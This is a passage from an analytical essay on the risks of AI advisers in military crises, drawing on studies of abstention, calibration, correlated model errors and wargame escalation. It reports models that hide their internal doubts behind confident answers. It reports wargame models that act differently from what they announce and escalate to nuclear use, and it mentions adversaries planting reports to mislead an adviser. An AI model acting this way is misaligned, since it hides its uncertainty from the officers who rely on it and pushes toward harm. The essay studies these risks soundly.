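*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also found that instructions help models recognize when not to answer. It tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, and many of the questions have no definite answer. Some rest on a false premise or leave out necessary information, and others have an answer that changed after the models' cutoffs. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions that a model declined. A prompt describing when to abstain raised recall without adding many false alarms, which were already rare.

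Better models were not reliably more likely to abstain from answering. Larger versions of Llama were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. On questions whose answers had changed since the cutoff, models with higher accuracy tended to abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models with their predecessors and found that extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. They suspect that this training rewards definite answers.

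The reasoning models' written reasoning often contained doubts, but their final answers were definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar gap, in which reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but do not state it. A staff could have a second program search the reasoning for doubts, but false alarms became more common when Kirichenko and colleagues included the reasoning in their scoring.

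The models in *AbstentionBench* date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may abstain more reliably. A more lasting limitation is that these tests mostly consist of factual questions and problems to solve. When an officer asks what the opponent will do next, there is no fact to recall and a useful adviser has to give an estimate, so a model that declines 99% of questions about recent news may still give a confident forecast.

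An adviser has a middle option between giving an estimate and refusing to answer. The training method in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* allows a model with no record of an event to add a vague hypothesis to its answer, provided it clearly labels it as a hypothesis.

### Low confidence and disagreement

A model's forecasts come with a stated confidence, which a staff could use as a warning signal, for example by flagging any estimate below 70%. This works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong.

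*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested this on 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all resolved after the models' cutoffs. The table shows each model's average confidence and how often it was wrong when it claimed more than 90% confidence.

| Model | Average confidence, all answers | Average confidence, wrong answers | Wrong when above 90% confident |
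|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 71.0% | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 76.9% | 27.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 69.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 80.4% | 32.4% |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4% | 76.3% | 31.1% |

The models were only one to five points less confident when they were wrong than when they were right, so no confidence threshold would cleanly separate good forecasts from bad. The American and Chinese models had much the same weakness. The source is a company preprint by one author, and its more detailed calibration tables appear to count "yes" outcomes instead of correct answers, so the simpler figures above are safer to use.

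Training can improve calibration. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) trained a small open model on about 2,100 forecasting questions, and the trained model had the lowest calibration error in a comparison that included Claude Opus 4.5. But no government has a comparable set of unprecedented crises with known outcomes to train on. A model trained to be well calibrated on elections and product launches may be badly calibrated on an attack against satellites.

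Developers could at least check whether a model's confidence falls at its training cutoff. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.1's Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, rose by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose by about 0.17 at its January 2025 cutoff. A useful confidence signal would drop at the same dates.

Another check is to put the same question to a model several times and see whether the answers differ. If a share pₖ of the answers gives answer k, one measure of disagreement is

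H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Ten identical answers give a disagreement, H, of 0, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. The staff would receive a warning whenever H exceeded a chosen threshold.

Asking a model the same question several times exposes invented details, because they tend to vary between answers, but it misses errors that come from something the model learned firmly in training. On the day after Maduro's capture, a model trained on data up to 2024 would probably have named him as Venezuela's president ten times out of ten.

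Asking several different models does not solve this problem. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave four Claude and two Qwen models 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation between the models' errors rose from 0.42 on questions resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.62 on questions resolved from mid-2025. Most of the increase came from the Claude models, which converged on cautious forecasts. The models therefore agreed more on the later questions, whose outcomes the Claude models were less likely to have seen in training, although three of the Claude models had cutoffs late enough to include some.

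### Detecting unusual reports

Software separate from the adviser can also look for unusual inputs. It converts each incoming report into a list of numbers, so that similar texts receive similar numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest report in an archive. It warns the staff if the distance exceeds a threshold. Setting the threshold so that 5% of past routine reports exceed it should give a false-alarm rate of about 5%, as long as routine reports stay the same. Nobody can set the miss rate this way, because that would require a representative sample of crises that have not happened yet.

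Such a detector would probably flag the name of an unknown weapon, but it could easily miss an unprecedented situation made of familiar parts. In the loss of early-warning satellites to an unidentified attacker, for example, each report might resemble something in the archive.

False alarms can also outnumber genuine warnings when novel cases are rare. Suppose an adviser handles 1,000 questions, of which ten are novel, and the detector catches nine of the ten. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also flags 99 ordinary questions, so only 9 of its 108 warnings are genuine. With a rate of 1%, about half of its warnings are genuine.

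A developer might instead have the system give a warning when the model assigns a report a very low probability. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, June 2025) suggests that this signal is unreliable. The study tested whether language models give improbable events a higher probability than impossible ones. It used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, with 154 pairs per test in English and 57 in Mandarin, on 35 models that had only been pretrained. A model was correct if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

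In the impossible sentences, an object did something that only a person or animal can do. In the adversarial condition, the impossible sentence contained a word related to the topic and the possible sentence contained an unrelated one. For example, the models compared the strange but possible "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" with the impossible "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake". Every model scored at or below chance, and the average was below chance in both languages, which means the models usually preferred the impossible sentence.

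The models did much better when the impossible word was also off-topic. But larger models did no better than smaller ones in the adversarial condition. In a separate series of ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion weights, none did better than chance at any stage of training. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on how typical an event is and how well its words fit the topic.

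This matters when a true report sounds implausible. A detector based on the model's surprise might flag a report that a fishing boat had disabled an early-warning radar, which is odd but possible. It might pass a report that a missile brigade had hit a city far beyond its missiles' range, which is impossible, because the report's words often appear together. An opponent could exploit this to plant a false report by keeping to the expected vocabulary.

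The study covers only one kind of impossibility, and it measured the probability models assign to sentences, not their answers to questions. A current chatbot would almost certainly explain, if asked, that a brake cannot write a parking ticket. A staff should therefore have the adviser explain whether a startling report is physically possible, rather than rely on the probability the model assigns to its wording.

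### What a staff can do with a warning

The first option is to slow down and wait for more evidence, as Petrov did in 1983, if there is time.

A staff can also call in people who know the country or the weapon, and who may know the officials involved. These people can question one another's assumptions. The headquarters has to keep them available, which becomes harder to justify if the AI adviser handles ordinary work well.

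The staff can also replace the adviser's forecast with a simple statistical one. On the questions resolved from mid-2025, the Claude models tested by Li, Li and Cong had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with about 0.216 for a program that always forecast the overall share of "yes" outcomes. The larger Qwen model did no better than this program, and the smaller one did worse. Nemkova's regression on recent violence also beat two language models. On an average question, then, a staff would lose little by switching to a base rate.

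The comparison favors the base rate, though, because the program used the share of "yes" outcomes among the test questions, which no forecaster knows in advance. The models also had no current documents. An unprecedented situation has no obvious base rate, because someone must first decide which past cases it resembles.

None of these options helps if the officer ignores the warning. Two aviation accidents show how that can happen. Before a Korean airliner hit a hill on Guam in 1997, officials had restricted the system that warns controllers there about low-flying aircraft because it produced too many false alarms. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend instead of their collision-avoidance system's instruction to climb. The other crew also descended, following their own system's instruction.

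Two accidents are too few to show how often people ignore machine warnings. But the cockpit system at least gave the crew an instruction, whereas a message that a case is unfamiliar leaves the officer to work out the next step under pressure, with a confident-looking estimate still on the screen. A headquarters could decide in advance that, after such a warning, staff will remove the estimate from the briefing and consult a named expert. It could then include novel cases in exercises and count how often officers follow the procedure.

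### When both sides receive a warning

Since rival advisers lack knowledge of mostly the same recent events, both might warn on the same morning that a crisis is new to them. If both staffs then slow down, diplomats and intelligence services gain time. But neither staff knows that the other has been warned. A government that fears its opponent is still moving quickly may be unwilling to wait, and an officer who learns only that the situation is unfamiliar may assume the worst.

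If both staffs replace their AI advisers with the same base rate or press report, they may still make the same error. Human experts trained in different countries are probably less alike. Either government could also ask the other directly what is happening, without revealing that its adviser had failed.

A working warning is useful even if the rival has none. If an adviser is wrong in 20% of novel cases and the warning helps its staff catch 60% of those errors, it misleads its government in 8% of novel cases, whatever the rival does. A state can get this benefit without a treaty or inspections. The main strategic drawback is delay, which an opponent could try to cause deliberately by feeding the adviser strange reports.

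Each government also benefits if its rival's AI adviser reliably warns when a case is new to it, because the rival is then less likely to misread that government's intentions and act on the mistake. Governments therefore have a reason to publish their methods for detecting novel cases, as long as the details do not help an opponent trigger false alarms.

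## Why separately built advisers fail on the same cases

If rival advisers' errors were unrelated, both advisers would seldom be wrong at once. Engineers once hoped to get this kind of protection in safety software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output, overriding any one team's mistake. The method delivers its full benefit only if the programs fail on different inputs. Much of what researchers learned about it in the 1980s also applies to language models.

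### Joint failure from difficulty alone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programs may fail together even if the teams never meet. Their central quantity is θ(x), the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on input x. For advisers, θ(x) can stand for the share of all models that developers might plausibly have built that would be wrong about case x. Two advisers drawn independently from this population are both wrong about the case with probability θ(x)². The average over all cases is

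P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E is the average and Var the variance. Multiplying the two advisers' average error rates gives only (E[θ])². The variance is the excess, and it is zero only if every case is equally hard. Any variation in difficulty therefore makes joint failure more common than independence predicts, even though neither adviser influences the other.

Suppose that 5% of cases are novel and that advisers are much worse at them:

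| Cases | Share of all cases | θ | Both advisers wrong, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 × 0.05² ≈ 0.24% |
| Novel | 5% | 0.6 | 0.05 × 0.6² = 1.80% |
| All | 100% | 0.0775 on average | 2.04% |

If the two advisers failed independently, they would fail together in 0.0775² ≈ 0.6% of cases, but they do so more than three times as often. Novel cases account for 39% of each adviser's errors and 88% of the joint failures. The correlation between the advisers' failures is about 0.20 across all cases, although it is zero among the novel cases and zero among the rest. A positive correlation on a mixed set of questions is therefore no evidence that the advisers share an origin.

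Eckhardt and Lee's model also shows when consulting more advisers makes errors more likely. With three advisers and a majority vote, the error rate in ordinary cases falls from 5% to 0.7%. In novel cases it rises from 60% to 65%, because each adviser is wrong more often than right.

Rival states may build their advisers so differently that different cases are hard for each. If θ_A and θ_B are the two sides' failure probabilities, then

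P(both wrong) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where the covariance, Cov, is positive if the same cases tend to be hard for both. Sudden events are hard for both sides, but a secret weapon is hard mainly for the side that does not own it. Suppose all the novel cases in the example involve new weapons, half of them belonging to each state, and that an adviser is wrong about its own side's weapons only 5% of the time. Both advisers are then wrong in 0.39% of cases, slightly below the 0.41% that independence predicts. This leaves out the owner's need to predict how its rival will interpret the weapon, which can make the errors coincide again.

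### What shared origin adds

In the calculations so far, one adviser's failure reveals nothing about the other's once the difficulty of the case is known. With shared origin, it does. If ρ is the correlation between the two advisers' failures within a class of equally hard cases, then

P(both wrong in that class) = θ² + ρθ(1 − θ).

A correlation of 0.5 between the advisers' failures in novel cases raises their joint failure rate in those cases from 36% to 48%, and their joint failure rate across all cases from about 2.0% to 2.6%. A government that replaced its adviser with a completely unrelated model of the same quality would bring the overall rate back to about 2.0%, so about three-quarters of the joint failures would remain.

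These proportions depend on the invented figures. Shared origin matters more when each adviser is usually right. If each were wrong in only 20% of novel cases, the same correlation would triple their joint failure rate, from 4% to 12%.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) gives a formal account of how shared training data can cause models to fail on the same cases. Suppose a rare kind of case makes up a fraction p of all cases, and several models learn from the same n examples. The probability that the examples include no case of this kind is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. If the examples include none, the models have no evidence about that kind of case and may all fail on it. If two developers had each drawn their own 1,000 examples, the probability that both samples lacked it would be 0.37², or about 14%. Tripling the size of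 the shared sample would reduce the 37% to about 5%. Retraining on the same examples with different random settings does little to fix a gap in the data.

Training advisers on separate data cannot help with a situation without precedent, because no developer has data on its outcome. The case is therefore hard for all of them. Shared origins can also affect how the advisers respond, for example if they learned from the same strategic essays or if similar fine-tuning taught them similar habits of caution.

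A related debate concerns many decision-makers using the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that two firms can both hire worse staff by adopting the same ranking, even if it is more accurate than the ones it replaces. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that several common objections to the practice fail.

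### The anti-missile programs

Knight and Leveson published the classic experiment on independence in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system that had to read radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the task with each other, but they could consult any reference works. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

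Knight and Leveson then ran the resulting 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the output with that of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and the rest were right more than 99% of the time. Still, eight of the 27 failed together on some inputs, and more than one program failed on the same input substantially more often than would be expected if their failures were independent. When asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

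That fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, but the students had also taken similar courses and may have used the same textbooks, so even this experiment cannot fully separate the effects of shared difficulty and shared origin.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and correct programs. They combined five agent systems, 23 models (including several versions of Alibaba's Qwen) and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial 200 tests, and 27 of those then ran a million inputs without failing. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Using a different agent system often made no difference. Of the 158 pairs in which the programs came from different agent systems and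 both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the faulty programs made the same geometric mistake. They had to check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given radius. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost on a straight line, the circle through them is very large, whereas the smallest circle that contains them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two.

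A later analysis of the students' programs had also traced most of their joint failures to a few faults, mainly in particular geometric calculations. The students had never seen the models' training data, which suggests that the geometry itself is hard. But the models learned from code written by people, so they may have picked up a common human mistake. The match between human and machine errors fits both explanations.

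Voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 to 131 when Ron and colleagues tested every possible group of three programs. Much of the gain came from outvoting one very poor program, which failed 10,469 times on its own, whereas the worst group of three failed 419 times. Rival governments don't get this benefit because their advisers never vote together. If Beijing's adviser is right and Washington's is wrong, the two have not failed together, but Washington still gets the wrong advice.

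### Models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses two public collections of multiple-choice results to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
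| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even those from different developers. In the Helm data, agreement was about five percentage points higher when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher, and about two points higher when the models shared a developer. If both sides upgrade their advisers, each will probably make fewer errors, but the remaining errors may be more alike. The difficulty of the questions could still explain this pattern, because the questions that the best models miss may be mostly those with a tempting wrong option.

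Kim and colleagues' measure covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it cannot show how often both fail on the same question.

Buyers may not recognise when two models share an origin. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. A government that picks an unusual supplier for diversity could end up with a model closely related to the one it wanted to avoid.

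Bradley (2024), in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, examined the results of 37 models on a test of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that all of them had missed. Independent errors cannot explain this, because even if each model had been wrong on 70% of the questions, the expected number missed by all 37 would be about 0.02. But very hard questions or faults in the test could produce the same result without any shared origin. On seven questions, at least 36 models gave the same "wrong" answer, and in six of those the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley considers such flaws exceptional in the test as a whole, but they show that near-unanimous errors need checking before anyone treats them as failures.

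A more recent test included several Chinese models. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. On average, the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, although this figure may be inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Voting worked better for Ron and colleagues because most of their programs were almost perfect.

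Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, fell into a tight group with the best models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. This is weak evidence that the models fail on the same questions, because the comparison also counts shared correct answers. Two models that are each right on about 86% of the questions would both be right on about 74% of them even if their errors were independent.

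### How alike the forecasts are

Forecasting questions resemble a crisis adviser's task more closely than multiple-choice tests do. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The questions resolved between May and July 2025, and all the models' training cutoffs came before the tournament began.

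Their measure of difference, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when two forecasts are identical and grows as they move apart. The forecasts of GPT-5 and China's Kimi K2.5 were close to those of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Those of Grok 4 and a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with extra training in forecasting differed more from Gemini's. On these questions, an American government that already used Gemini would have got a more different second opinion from Grok than from the Chinese model.

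Aitchison and colleagues tried all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models and averaging them. The best combination used every model except Kimi. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points. These figures have no margins of error and come from a single tournament with questions as varied as a Senate candidacy and a company's stock-market plans.

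Similar forecasts do not prove that the models share an origin either. Two independent experts who both judged the odds correctly would give the same forecast. The models also worked from research prepared in advance, and reading the same material would make their forecasts more alike regardless of their training.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) measured how strongly the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro correlate. Each model gave a probability for each of 568 Metaculus questions resolved between 2019 and 2025. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The errors correlated at 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, an average of 0.77.

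Many of the questions predate the models' cutoffs, so Spiro also checked whether the models might be remembering outcomes. This check removed 154 questions on which all three models were correct and more than 95% confident. On the remaining 414, the average correlation was 0.78.

| Brier score (lower is better) | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
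| 414 without suspected leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |

Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise". For comparison, the study cites a typical error correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

### Separating judgement from luck

The correlation of 0.78 overstates how similar the models' judgement is. If two people both forecast a 50% chance that a fair coin will land heads, both have an error of −0.5 when it lands heads and +0.5 when it lands tails. Their errors correlate perfectly, although neither made a mistake.

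To remove this effect, let q be the true probability of an outcome given the information available, p a model's forecast, and o the outcome. Then

p − o = (p − q) + (q − o).

The model's error of judgement is p − q. The rest, q − o, is luck, and it is the same for every forecaster. Suppose that luck is unrelated to judgement and that both models' errors have the same variance, T. Let V be the variance of luck, which is the average of q(1 − q), and C the covariance of the two models' judgement errors. The measured correlation is

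r = (C + V) / T.

Judgement errors alone have a variance of T − V, so their correlation is

r_J = C / (T − V) = (rT − V) / (T − V).

On the 414 filtered questions, r is 0.78 and the models' average Brier score, 0.234, can stand in for T. Nobody knows V, but the human crowd provides a limit. Its Brier score of 0.100 is the sum of V and the crowd's own mean squared error of judgement, so V cannot exceed 0.100 if the crowd and the models had the same information. If V is 0, r_J is 0.78. If V is 0.100,

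r_J = (0.78 × 0.234 − 0.100) / (0.234 − 0.100) ≈ 0.62.

If the assumptions hold, the correlation of judgement alone is therefore between roughly 0.62 and 0.78. With V at 0.100, even three models with unrelated judgement would show an error correlation of 0.100 / 0.234 ≈ 0.43. This is above the human range Spiro cites, so the human figures may come from tasks in which luck played a smaller part. Spiro's statement that the models' correlation is three to five times the human one may therefore not be a fair comparison.

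The lower limit of 0.62 depends on three assumptions:

- The Brier score equals the error variance only if a model's errors average zero, but all three models overestimated the chance of "yes". If the removed questions contributed almost nothing to this bias, correcting for it lowers the limit to about 0.58.
- The crowd must not have known more than the models. If its forecasts were made shortly before the outcomes, it had seen news that the models lacked, and V could be larger than 0.100. At a V of about 0.18, r_J would be zero. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, early human forecasts on other Metaculus questions scored about 0.24, so this is a serious possibility.
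- The models must not remember any of the remaining outcomes. Where they do, luck contributes less to their errors, and subtracting all of V removes too much.

The leak filter removes questions on which all three models were confidently right but keeps those on which all three were confidently wrong. The removed questions can include easy ones as well as ones whose outcomes the models remembered, so the filter probably discards some correct forecasts that didn't rely on memory. It also keeps questions whose outcome only one or two of the models remembered. The same calculation on all 568 questions gives a range of 0.56 to 0.77, so the filter raises the lower limit by about 0.06.

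Even a correct value of r_J would not isolate the effect of shared origin, since a misleading question can mislead forecasters who have nothing in common. Spiro reports that on questions resolved before ChatGPT's launch, the human crowd overestimated "yes" in much the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87, and suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing. If so, human analysts are a less independent check than they appear, but the correlation rests on only five subjects and could be due to chance.

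### Whether novelty makes errors more alike

All these measurements come mainly from ordinary questions, and three of them, by Kim, Bradley and Spiro, used models that are now old. The decisive question for rival advisers is whether their errors become more alike in novel cases.

There is a plausible reason to expect this. Models that can recall an answer differ in what they happen to remember, whereas models that cannot may all fall back on similar priors. The increase that Li, Li and Cong found, from an error correlation of 0.42 on older questions to 0.62 on later ones, seems to support it. But luck could produce such an increase by itself. A model that remembers an outcome is not exposed to luck, while a model that has to forecast it is. Suppose the variance of two models' judgement errors stays at 0.10 and their correlation at 0.4. If the models remember enough to escape luck entirely,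 the measured correlation is 0.40. If luck then adds a variance of 0.08, it becomes

(0.04 + 0.08) / (0.10 + 0.08) ≈ 0.67,

although the models' judgement is no more alike than before.

Models might also give different answers when their training data doesn't cover a question, as Llama and GPT-4o did when they gave opposite forecasts for Israel. Manrique and colleagues' test includes one question about a 2024 ruling by Colombia's Constitutional Court, which they believe was too recent for the models' training data. Only one of the 15 models answered correctly, whereas random guessing would have produced about four correct answers. The models may have shared a tendency to choose the same wrong option, but this is only one question, and 15 random guessers would do this badly about 8% of the time.

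Rival advisers can fail together more often in novel crises even if their errors become less correlated, provided their accuracy falls far enough. Suppose two advisers are each wrong in 5% of ordinary cases, with a correlation of 0.8 between their errors. Both are then wrong in about 4% of those cases. If each is wrong in 60% of novel cases, with no correlation, both are wrong in 36%.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

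None of the studies above compares familiar and novel cases while controlling for luck and difficulty. An experiment that did so would need at least two American and two Chinese models, each kept at a fixed version. Four models would give one American pair, one Chinese pair and four mixed pairs, so researchers could check whether models from rival countries fail together as often as models from the same country.

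The researchers would then write questions in matched pairs, one about an event before all the models' cutoffs and one about an event after them. Both questions might ask whether a government would respond with force within 30 days to the seizure of a ship. The earlier events would have to be obscure enough that the models could not recall the outcomes. Asking the models what they recall would identify some remembered outcomes but probably not all, since the models in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* benefited from remembered outcomes without mentioning them in their written reasoning.

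Human forecasters would answer the same questions from the same documents. Luck affects them exactly as it affects the models, so it drops out of the comparison if the researchers subtract covariances:

(C_models + V) − (C_humans + V) = C_models − C_humans.

If the covariance between the models' errors rises more after the cutoff than the covariance between human forecasters' errors, that would point to a shared origin for the models' errors. If both covariances rise by the same amount, shared difficulty is the likelier explanation. The human forecasters should come from both countries and work separately, because people who attended the same staff college may also make the same mistakes.

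The experiment would need about 130 novel cases to distinguish a joint failure rate of 36% from one of 48%, with a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Researchers could easily find that many questions about events after the training cutoff, but not that many situations without precedent. They would have to invent most of those. An invented crisis has no outcome to check the answers against, so experts would have to judge them, and the experts might share the models' blind spots.

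Either government could do much of this experiment without the other's cooperation, because it can run the rival country's open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's or gpt-oss-120b, on its own computers. But neither side can copy the rival's finished adviser, whose military fine-tuning and secret documents could make the two advisers' errors less alike than those of the public models.

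## Whether the errors point the same way, and what that does to a crisis

Two advisers that are wrong about the same case may still err in different directions. "The same direction" also has two meanings, and errors that match in one sense lead to a different crisis than errors that match in the other.

### The same claim or the same tilt

Two advisers may make the same false claim about the world. Suppose two states are about to fight over an island, and both advisers forecast a short war, as some models did early in the Middle East war of 2026. The attacker lands its troops without calling up reserves. The defender fires most of its long-range missiles in the first few days, expecting not to need them later. A month later, neither has what it needs for a long war.

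Each adviser may instead err in its own side's favour. Suppose patrol boats from states A and B collide, and both governments demand an apology. A's adviser gives an 80% chance that B will back down within a week and a 10% chance that A will. B's adviser gives the same figures the other way round. A sends warships to hurry B along. B's staff expects A to back down, so it assumes the warships are a bluff and puts coastal missiles on alert. A's staff then assumes the alert is a bluff, and neither side backs down.

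Both advisers have made the same mistake about their opponents, but a test that scores one question at a time would not show it. A's adviser is off by 0.8 on whether B would back down, while B's adviser is off by 0.1. The figures are reversed on whether A would back down. The error correlations in Spiro's study come from models that answered the same questions without representing a side, so they cannot reveal this kind of error.

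A mistaken belief that the other side is bluffing is also harder to correct. By the third week of a war, both sides can see that a forecast of two weeks was wrong, but each can keep explaining the other's defiance as one last bluff.

### When both advisers expect no change

The status-quo answer, such as ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, delays a government's response. Suppose the allies of two rival powers start fighting overnight, and both powers' advisers dismiss the first reports as rumours. Neither power then restrains its ally in the hours when a ceasefire would be easiest to get.

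But a shared delay can be safer than a one-sided one, because neither side gains a head start it might be tempted to use. The delay does no harm if neither government could have done anything useful that day. If the startling report is a false alarm, disbelieving it keeps both sides calm.

Models do not always lean this way. Spiro's forecasts lean towards "yes", which usually means predicting change, because forecasting questions tend to be about whether something will happen. A model may therefore describe the present as it was at its cutoff and still predict too much change.

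### Escalation in simulated crises

If both advisers lean towards escalation, the crisis speeds up. This worry comes from two 2024 experiments with models that developers have long since replaced. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the one by Rivera and colleagues, in which a single model played eight nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated at first, in no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and mentions similar results for 12 newer models.

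Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US-China wargame. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the models could be more aggressive than the experts and changed their answers when the scenario changed.

Neither crisis was very novel. Rivera's nations were invented, but the simulations began from an invasion, a cyberattack or a neutral situation. Strategists have written about a war between the United States and China for decades. One model played every nation in Rivera's simulations, so they cannot show whether rival models would have behaved differently.

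In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set different models against each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The software occasionally made a chosen action more severe to simulate an accident.

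| Share of games in which the model reached | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Gemini chose all-out war once, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of accidents. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and strikes.

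All three models escalated readily, but in different ways. Claude did what it announced when the stakes were low and often went further once they rose. Gemini was unpredictable throughout. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight.

The models also differed in how they misjudged their opponents' next moves. On a scale where all-out war counts as 1,000, GPT-5.2 underestimated the opponent's next move by 43 points on average. Gemini overestimated it by 55, and Claude had almost no bias. A state advised by GPT-5.2 would therefore tend to be too relaxed about a rival advised by Gemini, while the rival would tend to be too alarmed.

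When an opponent broke its own pattern, however, the forecasts went wrong in the same direction. Claude and Gemini both forecast that GPT-5.2 would remain restrained, before it escalated late in their games. In one game, GPT-5.2 had chosen conventional operations for five turns and Claude forecast a sixth, but GPT-5.2 crossed the nuclear threshold. In another, Gemini expected an all-out conventional effort, and GPT-5.2 chose a nuclear campaign. Payne reports that the models had often spotted the danger signs but still forecast restraint. These are selected examples, but the forecasts resemble status-quo answers, in which an opponent is expected to carry on as before.

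Crises between two copies of the same model stayed calm in one game and escalated quickly in another. In a scenario about an alliance's credibility, GPT-5.2 against itself lasted 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude against Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and ended after 16 turns. Each copy of GPT-5.2 acted with restraint, so a forecast of restraint was accurate. In another scenario, Claude against itself reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7. These are single games, so they prove little beyond showing that both outcomes are possible.

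Payne deliberately based the two powers in his crisis on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1958 to 1962, a period covered extensively in models' training data. He argues that wholly novel states would test a different question, arguably one less relevant to policy. That question is still the one that matters for novel crises.

A simpler experiment found more agreement between American and Chinese models. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8 Max, how willing they were to order a war. Each prompt described five things as low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. The average answer was only 21 on a scale from 0 to 100. The chance of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 of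 the 20 models.

If both advisers weigh the chance of success this heavily, overestimating it would push both governments towards war. A bias towards one's own side could therefore do the most damage in this estimate. Chupilkin's hypothetical war had no setting or history, so it was neither a familiar crisis nor a novel one, and the models did not have to estimate the chance of success themselves.

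### Expectations attached to countries

Models may also predict a country's behavior from what they have learned about similar countries. These predictions can differ between models, as Llama's and GPT-4o's opposite forecasts for Israel showed.

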